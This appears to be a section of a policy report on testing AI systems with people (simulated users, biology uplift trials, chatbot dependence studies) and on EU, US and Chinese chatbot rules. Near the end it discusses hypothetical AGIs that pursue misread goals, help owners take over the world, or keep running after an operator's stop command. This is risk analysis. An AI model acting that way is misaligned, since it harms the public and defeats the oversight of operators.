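Simulated users are attractive because they cost little and don't get tired. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase, and all of them dealt with the same AI agent.

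To compare behaviour, the researchers counted features of the messages, such as politeness or expressions of doubt. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its similarity score is:

2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

If people expressed doubt in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the score would be 2 × 5 ÷ 25 × 100, or 40. Identical values score 100. Zhou and colleagues averaged these scores within each of four kinds of behaviour (style, sharing information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors). They then averaged the four results with two other scores, one for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its success rates with people, and one for how closely ratings of the conversation matched people's ratings.

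The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulators were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and quietly adjusted to the agent's mistakes instead of complaining as a person would. This made the agent's task easier and inflated its success rate. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so simulators may not improve automatically as AI advances.

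Some of the results were better. The study sorted tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each level. The agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of about 10 percentage points, while two groups of people differed from each other by about 8. A simulator can therefore get the overall success rate nearly right while behaving quite unlike a customer, but a tester who wants to know why users fail also needs realistic behaviour. The human participants were also playing a part, so the gap between simulators and customers with their own money at stake may be wider.

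*SIM-UT* (2026) describes a more modest use of simulated patients, based on real conversations with medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. Local teams checked that the patients were plausible. The simulations exposed unsafe behaviour, which the developers fixed by changing the instructions and the software around the model. The paper says that simulation reduces but doesn't eliminate the failures that reach real users, and that developers still have to monitor the chatbot in use and should recheck the fixes after every model update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the patient and the examiner, and the Indian chatbot was also a Claude model. An examiner may under-report faults it shares, although here it only compared the chatbot's output and the course of the conversation with answers set beforehand.

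If simulated users are easier for a chatbot to handle than real ones, passing a test with them is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe, though failing one is still a reason to investigate. A regulator could sensibly let a provider use simulations to find faults but not as evidence of safety.

### Trials of help with dangerous tasks

Some trials, often called "uplift studies", measure whether AI helps people do harm. Researchers give novices a task that stands in for part of a dangerous one, let half of them use AI, and compare how far each group gets. Testing the model alone is not enough, because even if a model can describe the right procedure, a novice may not be able to get that description from it or carry out the steps.

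*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that model steps in producing a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

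Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also got further on average, with higher completion rates than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the data pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

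The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few people finishing in either group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, they would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The 153 participants were scheduled for nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time, and the larger trial would have needed about 100,000.

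*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) responds to this kind of difficulty by arguing that researchers should stop seeking statistical power in such studies and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators are not currently making yes-or-no decisions on the results. Such descriptions are useful. Hong and colleagues learned that both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model will also want to know how large an effect the study has ruled out.

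An uplift study can also mislead in the opposite direction from a product test. The maker of a medical chatbot benefits from unusually capable participants, while the maker of a model that might help with weapons benefits if participants are incompetent, badly trained or few, because the reassuring result is no difference between groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and that most of the experts interviewed wanted participants in tests of a model's maximum capability to have AI training or experience. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups, but say that more skilled users might have done better.

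A null result with mid-2025 models is therefore fairly weak evidence about later ones. It can't serve as an upper limit, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It does provide a baseline, because someone who tests a 2027 model can compare the results with how novices did with the internet alone. Newer models could make a large difference if participants were held back by wrong answers, which the models often gave in one of the tasks, but better answers might not help much if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. Both seem to have played a part, so the trial would have to be run again to measure how much newer models help.

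### Loneliness and dependence

Unlike the accuracy of a medical answer, the effects of talking to a chatbot every day may emerge slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four at OpenAI.

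Participants were randomly assigned to use a text chatbot, a chatbot with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive voice. They were also randomly assigned to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, time with other people on a scale of 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use on scales of 1 to 5.

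The effects of these assignments were small. At equal amounts of use, people with the expressive voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent than those who typed, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The neutral voice reduced loneliness by 0.04 points compared with typing. Personal topics made people 0.03 points lonelier than free conversation did, but 0.06 points less dependent. The advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot more.

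Journalists and lawmakers are more likely to notice that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The coefficient for daily use, which measures how the final score changes as use increases, was 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. A trial could test whether heavy use causes these outcomes by asking a random half of heavy users to cut down.

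The trial also cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall, because every participant was given one. Loneliness fell by 0.02 points on average, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the results provide almost no evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours. The average participant was also barely dependent, scoring 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. Rules for companion chatbots are mostly meant to protect the few people who might be seriously harmed, and an average over this group could hide such harm.

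### What the 2026 trial guidelines require

These trials differ so much in design that regulators would struggle to compare them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines, drawn partly from medicine, psychology and economics.

The comparison group determines which question a trial answers. The guidelines allow a group with no tool, a dummy interface, another tool or people's usual practice, as long as researchers justify the choice. They also recommend that both groups have the same interface apart from the AI. This is the best way to isolate what the AI contributes, but it doesn't reflect what people would use at home without the AI. A regulator deciding whether to allow a medical chatbot would learn more from the Oxford trial's comparison with search engines and health websites.

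Researchers should define whom the participants represent and measure their experience with AI and the subject matter before assigning them to groups. People who sign up for paid online studies tend to be comfortable with technology, so their results may overstate how well a product aimed at everyone would work.

Participants usually can't be blinded to whether they have AI, so the guidelines concentrate on blinding the people who judge the results. Hong and colleagues did this well by having two coordinators collect and mix the samples, so that the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. This kind of blinding isn't possible when participants rate their own loneliness in a questionnaire.

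The guidelines also require researchers to name one main outcome in advance. A company free to pick its outcome after the Oxford trial could have reported only whether people chose the right level of care, where its chatbot did as well as existing sources. That is arguably the better outcome for judging safety, though, because people can be wrong about their condition and still go to hospital when they need to.

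The guidelines would lower the usual threshold for statistical significance from 5% to 0.5% for new claims. Fang and colleagues' finding that personal topics increased loneliness, with a p-value of 0.02, would then count only as suggestive. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes harm harder to detect. A trial to detect the doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 540 people in each group instead of 320. This seems the wrong trade-off for uplift studies, because missing a real danger is usually worse than investigating a false one. The guidelines also suggest equivalence testing, which tests whether the data rule out an effect of a given size and is better suited to a regulator's question.

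Finally, researchers should use one version of the model throughout and record which one, because a company may update a model without announcing it. Hong and colleagues instead chose to add GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, because a real novice could have switched to them. This made the trial more realistic, but the trial cannot show what the newer models contributed.

The guidelines suggest checking for overclaiming by restating the finding with its population, AI, outcome, comparison and period. Restated this way, the Oxford result is that among UK adults who imagined being ill in 2024, access to one of three chatbots reduced the share who named a relevant condition from 47% with their usual sources to at most 34.5%. That is much narrower than "AI gives bad medical advice". Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes trials better, and the paper recommends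 that regulators treat them as a starting point.

### What each method can support

Regulators can also use evidence that doesn't come from experiments. Usage logs record what people ask. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned someone's own symptoms or condition. Incident reports record harm that has already happened, such as the crashes that led to Tesla's recall.

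| Method | Cost | Speed | Realism | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | From hundreds of dollars online to very high in a laboratory | Days to months, plus analysis | Moderate; people often act a part | Approval, refusal or a claim that the product caused an effect |
| Simulated users | Very low | Hours | Low | A search for faults, and checks after each update |
| Usage logs | Low for the provider | Continuous | High for what people type; nothing on what they do next | A decision about which uses to test |
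| Incident reports | Low to collect, high to investigate | Only after harm | High | An investigation, warning or recall |

Trial costs vary more than the table shows. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of whether chatbots with hidden motives can change people's beliefs, paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes. At that rate, paying the 115 people in its follow-up cost about $460. If Hong and colleagues had paid their participants $20 an hour, they would have spent nearly half a million dollars before laboratory expenses.

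Trials can be quick and realistic when they are part of an existing service. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of AI support for clinicians that included 9,702 patient visits in 12 weeks. The AI cost about four cents per patient. Chatbot providers already compare versions of their products on large numbers of users, so they could run safety trials in much the same way, with consent.

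A chatbot's logs can show that thousands of people asked about chest pain, but not which of them stayed at home. An incident report may describe one who stayed at home and died, without recording how many others went to hospital in time on the chatbot's advice. A provider could estimate a rate of harm by linking the two sources, but it would have to ask users about their health afterwards or obtain their medical records, and many would refuse.

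For a medical chatbot, a regulator might ask the provider to choose test scenarios using logs, find and fix obvious faults using simulated users, and base the release decision on a randomised trial. After release, the provider would repeat the simulations with every update and report incidents. The trial is the most expensive part and the one a provider would most like to replace with simulations, but on present evidence the regulator should not allow this.

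### Do trials age too fast?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, acting early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Trials seem to make the dilemma worse because their results take months to appear. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024, and University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) announced publication about 15 months later, on 10 February 2026, though a preprint had circulated in between. Hong and colleagues' paper appeared six months after their last session. By the time such results appear, a company can usually reply that its new model is better.

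Whether a finding still holds for newer models depends on how progress affects the result. Better models should help novices more in an uplift study, so a reassuring result soon goes out of date. A finding that AI gives substantial help with something dangerous would remain a warning for later models, unless companies added safeguards that worked. A bad result on medical advice may go out of date, because newer models may ask better questions. Nobody knows whether newer models will make people more or less dependent on them. A more pleasant chatbot might be harder to give up, or its developer might have trained it to encourage people to see their friends.

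Some findings also hold when the model changes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs by an average of 15.7 points, and a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted them by 15.8. Those models date from about the same period, so the match is weak evidence that an effect would hold across models two years apart, but researchers can test that too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned participants who talked to a chatbot to either GPT-4o or the much newer GPT-5.2. Trials with this design can show whether the effect depends on the model, which gives readers some basis for guessing what the next model will do.

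The easiest remedy is to keep the trial ready and run it again. The Oxford team has already done the slow work of writing scenarios and agreeing on the answers. Researchers would need about 240 people in each of two groups, each given one scenario, to have an 80% chance of detecting whether a new model raises users from 34.5% to the control group's 47%. Paying participants $12 an hour for 20 minutes would cost less than $2,000 in total. A provider could afford that for every major release, and a regulator could require the results within weeks, without waiting for journal publication.

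This doesn't work for everything. A trial of four weeks of chatbot use can't be done in an afternoon, and few organisations could repeat the laboratory trial for each new model. For such slow trials, a regulator may have to act on results from older models and set a date for reviewing the rule. Regulators do face the evidence dilemma in these cases, but the delay in getting evidence on medical advice is mostly avoidable.

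## What rules for general-purpose models and chatbots say about users

The main rules for general-purpose AI rarely require trials with users, even where such trials would be cheap. European rules for general-purpose models focus on what a model can do. American and Chinese rules for companion chatbots specify how companies must treat users, but mostly do not require evidence that the treatment helps.

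### The AI Act's duties for model providers

Under the AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

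Providers could pass on a lot of knowledge about users through their duty to inform downstream companies. For example, a firm that builds a tutoring product would benefit from knowing that pupils tend to believe the model when it is wrong. The Act requires providers to give such firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but its list of minimum contents consists of items such as intended tasks, acceptable use and technical formats. A provider can fill in the Code of Practice's documentation form without knowing how people react to the model's answers.

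The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Of the four risks, only harmful manipulation is itself an effect on people's beliefs or behaviour. The chapter limits it to strategic distortion that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That would cover a model that could sway an election, but probably not a chatbot that a lonely teenager uses compulsively.

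Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including risks to public mental health. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Emotional dependence may not meet the first condition, because people formed attachments to much weaker chatbots years ago.

Elsewhere, users appear mostly in lists of optional methods. A signatory can gather background information by surveying laypeople, searching the web or reading the literature. It can evaluate a model with an uplift study or a set of questions and answers. After release, it can collect feedback from users or monitor public forums. In its report to the AI Office, the signatory must describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, but it can base those expectations on assumptions as long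 as it explains them. None of the chapter's ten commitments specifically requires a signatory to find out whether people can use the model effectively or notice its mistakes.

On a strict reading, the AI Office could still argue that a provider that tested manipulation only on simulated users had fallen short. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, and researchers have already run manipulation trials with people. The provider would reply that the chapter lists simulations among its examples of evaluation methods.

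### Incident reports and missing standards

The chapter's firmest duty concerning users is to report serious incidents. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a person's death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. (The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.) Later reports must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs.

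Even a reasonable suspicion of an indirect role in the harm counts. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. If someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the provider may never learn of it unless the family complains or a newspaper reports it. The chapter calls for signatories to review police and media reports and to inform users how to report incidents, which should help. It doesn't call for them to follow up a sample of users, which could reveal harm that nobody had connected with the chatbot.

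According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Without those standards, no provider can gain a presumption of conformity for such a model, even by signing the Code. Providers that haven't signed must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The gap also means that no technical text describes what a good study of users would involve. A future standard could fill part of the gap, for example by specifying how to test for manipulation with human participants. But it could not easily add a general usability requirement, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models don't include usability.

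### What the companion chatbot laws require

Companion chatbots are systems that people talk to for company, advice or romance. New York's first law on them has applied since November 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA as *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, and the law exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could argue that its general-purpose chatbot falls under this exemption.

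California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026 and covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, whatever their purpose. Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the second law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

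| | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force; duties for minors end on 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Disclosure | Tell all users they are not talking to a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | Tell users it is AI if a reasonable person would be misled; always tell known minors | Tell children it is AI, and repeat this periodically in long conversations |
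| Breaks and limits | None | Remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day; only a parent can change this |
| Crisis response | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service | As in SB 243; if the threat is credible and imminent, also notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line |
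| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day | None set by the law; injured users can claim at least $1,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation; harmed children can also sue |

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) removes the special duties for minors in California's SB 243, apparently from 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California would have no specific requirement to remind a child to take a break. Companies may well keep the reminders anyway, and the general duties on disclosure and crisis response continue.

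From July, Adam's Law will also require companies that let children use their chatbots to switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default. They must take reasonable measures to prevent behaviours such as expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively. A chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. A company that wants its chatbot to diagnose children would therefore have to deal with the FDA, which may expect the company to test the chatbot with representative users.

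New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Hochul signed a law that bans twelve categories of chatbot features from 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots may not pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with minors. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) adds that the bans protect any user whose age the company hasn't checked, and that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law exempts customer service and technical assistance chatbots only if they can't discuss other topics, so it probably covers most general-purpose chatbots.

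China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user said they intended to kill or harm themselves, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use services for emotional companionship. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

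### Is there evidence for these duties?

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defended the repeated disclosure in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it as human anyway, and that an interruption may stop an emotional attachment from developing. If he is right, users already know most of what the notice tells them, so any benefit would have to come from the interruption, and an unrelated message might work as well.

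The notice may do more for people who don't realize they are talking to an AI, such as young children. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A company could easily investigate whether its chatbot's users are mistaken by asking them, but neither the AI Act nor SB 243 requires this.

The three-hour interval has even less evidence behind it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening would never see a three-hour reminder. No participant in the dependence trial described earlier averaged anywhere near that much, so lawmakers can't use it to decide whether one, two or three hours is the right limit. In its analysis of a bill related to Adam's Law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the full effects of turning to AI instead of human connection "are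 unknown", although it thought many studies suggested that chatbots are addictive.

Lawmakers don't have to wait for certainty before protecting children, and a reminder takes almost no effort to add. But a useless reminder can do harm if lawmakers believe they have dealt with the problem. A provider could test reminders by randomly assigning adult users to different intervals between them, all within the legal limit, and comparing how long users keep chatting and how they feel a week later.

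Adam's Law limits time more strictly, and a block at one hour will end more sessions than a reminder. Whether the block helps children depends on what they do next. The daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots, so a child with accounts at three companies could still talk for six hours. Another child might lose a source of help late at night, though the law's crisis measures should reduce this risk.

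An earlier version of SB 243 addressed the causes of long sessions. It restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals and features that encourage more use, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law has neither restriction. Under Adam's Law, which brings back part of the idea, chatbots must not discourage children from taking breaks or suggest that they need to return frequently.

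Crisis referrals are easier to defend, because a person who expresses suicidal thoughts may need help immediately and showing a phone number is unlikely to do much harm. The difficulty is detecting which messages should prompt a referral. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out, doesn't specify which methods are appropriate.

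From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous year. The law limits the reports to this number and descriptions of the protocols, so the Office wouldn't learn from them how many people in crisis a chatbot missed or how many people contacted the service. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis and each make 10,000 referrals. The first refers 9,000 of the users in crisis and 1,000 other people by mistake. The second refers 4,000 of the users in crisis and 6,000 others by mistake. Both companies would report the same number, although the second chatbot missed six times as many people in crisis.

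### One test with real users

Adam's Law has one recognisable human factors requirement. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, a company that admits children must test its interface with representative samples of children and parents to ensure that they can find and use the safety features, such as parental controls.

The law sets no sample size or pass mark. Two years is a long time for a product that may change every few weeks. The test covers only the controls, so a chatbot could pass because every parent found the time limit, even if its conversations made children more dependent. Families can sue over harm from violations of most of the law's safeguards for children, but only public prosecutors can enforce the testing requirement.

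The rest of the law relies more on companies' own analysis. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It may rely entirely on public benchmarks if it explains why it did no other evaluation. An earlier version of the bill would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, which is closer to a performance requirement (CalMatters, 2026). Companies could reasonably have complained that they didn't know how much risk was unreasonable, but they would have had a strong reason to measure the risk.

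### The rest of American policy

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Many of the binding rules for specific uses come from the states. At the federal level, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

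Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The standards could require a company to test its chatbot with the public or to count complaints of harm, but they could also cover only security and staffing. The auditors will probably look for evidence about users only if the standards require it.

California and New York also have laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses and any restrictions. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage,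 so separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to would not meet the definition, even if there were 60 of them.

State attorneys general have instead used consumer protection law to address harm to individual users. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Tech Policy Press reported that month that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

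Such a case depends partly on what users understood and what the company knew about them. The states could use OpenAI's own research and logs, if they obtain them, to show that the company knew its product was riskier than it told the public. OpenAI could use the same kind of evidence to show that its protections work. But a company that fears lawsuits may decide it is safer not to study its users, since a study that finds harm could be used against it in court. A legal duty to study users would weaken this incentive.

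### Could a company comply without studying its users?

Studying users here means collecting evidence on how people respond to a product. Checking someone's age or scanning messages for certain phrases doesn't count.

| Instrument | What a company must know about users | Could it comply without studying them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Little beyond intended uses; serious incidents for the most advanced models | Yes |
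| Safety chapter of the Code | Past and expected uses; serious incidents | Probably, unless the AI Office insists on trials of manipulation |
| New York's 2025 chatbot law | Whether someone expresses suicidal thoughts | Yes |
| New York's 2026 chatbot law | Whether someone is a minor | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | Whether someone expresses suicidal thoughts; the number of referrals | Yes, if it can borrow methods from other people's research |
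| California's Adam's Law | Age; risks to children; whether families can use the safety features | Not after 2027, if it admits children |
| China's draft measures | Each user's emotional state and dependence | It would have to monitor users, but not test whether its interventions helped |
| State frontier-model laws | Intended uses; critical incidents | Yes |
| White House accord | Depends on the standards due in January | Not yet clear |

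A rule can be well designed even if the answer is "yes". The frontier-model laws deal mainly with disasters, and one skilled attacker can cause a disaster however well the product works for ordinary people. Capability tests suit that problem. They are also quick to repeat after an update and should give similar results in different laboratories. A developer that only sells access to its model may know little about the people who use it, and requiring it to study them could lead it to collect private conversations it would otherwise never see. If legislators required user studies for every possible use, the studies would have to cover the hundreds of combinations of tasks, users and interfaces described earlier.

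These arguments are much weaker for a company that runs its own chatbot, because it designs the interface, holds the logs and can invite users to join a study. The Code already reflects this difference by requiring signatories that offer products based on their own models to monitor the model as part of those products. Capability tests also miss harms that arise from how people use a system, as in the Oxford medical trial, and they reveal little about dependence.

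Barrett and colleagues' voluntary profile for general-purpose models follows NIST's framework by including the types of users and their expectations among the things developers should understand and document. This can easily become paperwork, because a developer could quickly write a plausible description without meeting a user.

Legislators could do better by asking large chatbot providers to test the safeguards the law already requires. A company that has to show break reminders would measure whether people took breaks, and one that has to detect suicidal thoughts would report how many test messages its system missed and how many it wrongly flagged. These questions would be narrow enough to answer, and the answers would help legislators replace limits they had guessed. California will move in this direction from 2029, when auditors of the largest companies that admit children must describe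 how those companies tested whether their safeguards worked. The full audit reports will be confidential once they reach the attorney general, and the public will get only a high-level summary.

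## Analysing the risks of AGI before it exists

A provider can test a break reminder because the chatbot and its users already exist. Some human factors researchers want to start before a system is built, so that developers and regulators can prepare controls in time. They have analysed hypothetical systems, including an AGI that runs a state's roads and another that flies combat aircraft.

### Why study whole systems?

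Human factors researchers study sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and machines depend on one another to get something done. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why they study the whole system. Important information about its software never reached some of the FAA engineers responsible for approving it, and someone who examined only the software or only the pilots would have missed that.

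In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon argues that AI needs safety controls for every interaction in the wider system, not just for the technology. He and two colleagues began arguing for a human factors role in AGI in 2019. In The Conversation's *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, they imagined an AGI that is told to prevent HIV and decides to kill everyone who carries it. The danger here comes from a badly specified goal, and human factors specialists already spend much of their time finding out what people actually want from a machine.

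Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, examined a longer fictional case, that of Prometheus, an AI the physicist Max Tegmark invented for his book *Life 3.0*. Prometheus starts as a company's secret project, improves its own design, makes a fortune and helps its owners take over the world. Salmon and his co-authors sorted human factors methods into fifteen categories and considered what each could contribute to the design of such a system. They concluded that all fifteen could help, although some would need extending. This leaves open where a developer should begin, and Salmon wrote two years later that the field urgently needed to clarify which methods to use and when.

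Research on AGI also lacked concrete cases. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 and found only 16 eligible articles. Half were philosophical discussions, and only three specified what the AGI would do. The review excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where much of the work on AI safety appears, so the low number partly reflects its criteria. But researchers have to decide what a machine is for before they can work out who would have to step in when it fails, so the group started to invent AGI systems with specific jobs.

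### Breaking nodes and breaking links

To illustrate the group's two main methods, suppose the waterworks from the earlier example replaces its dosing system with an AGI that also buys chemicals, controls the pressure and warns residents when the water is unsafe. One operator can still overrule it.

The first method starts with work domain analysis, which describes a system in levels, from its purpose at the top to its equipment at the bottom. Each item is a node, linked upward to the reasons for having it and downward to the means of achieving it. The analyst then "breaks" one node at a time, by supposing that it fails or that the AGI disregards it, and follows the links to see what else would go wrong.

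| Level | Node | What could happen if it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply safe drinking water | The AGI pursues only the word "safe" and cuts off the supply, since water that nobody receives can't poison anyone |
| Value | Keep water affordable | The AGI buys ever purer chemicals and residents' bills double |
| Function | Warn residents | People drink contaminated water |
| Process | Measure chlorine | The AGI sets the dose from old readings |
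| Equipment | Valve | Contaminated water reaches the supply main |

Any automated plant could suffer the last three failures. The first two can happen even when all the equipment works, because the AGI achieves one thing at the expense of another.

The second method looks at communication. It builds on Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, a framework researchers have used to study naval warfare, air traffic control and railway maintenance, according to *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*. Analysts draw separate networks of the tasks, the agents (people, organisations and machines) that carry them out, and the information they use. They note which information has to pass along each link between tasks or agents. Then they remove one piece of information at a time and write down what could go wrong.

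| From | To | Missing information | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | AGI | Test results | The AGI never learns that its chlorine sensor reads too high |
| AGI | Operator | Plan to lower the pressure | She mistakes the planned drop for a burst pipe and shuts the plant down |
| Operator | AGI | Stop command | The AGI continues |
| AGI | Residents | Warning | They drink the water |

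In this example, the AGI exchanges information with three other agents, which makes six links if each direction counts separately. With three pieces of information on each link, the analyst has 18 cases to consider. Splitting "residents" into households and hospitals would add two links and six cases without making the plant more dangerous. The number of risks an analyst finds therefore depends partly on how finely she divides the system.

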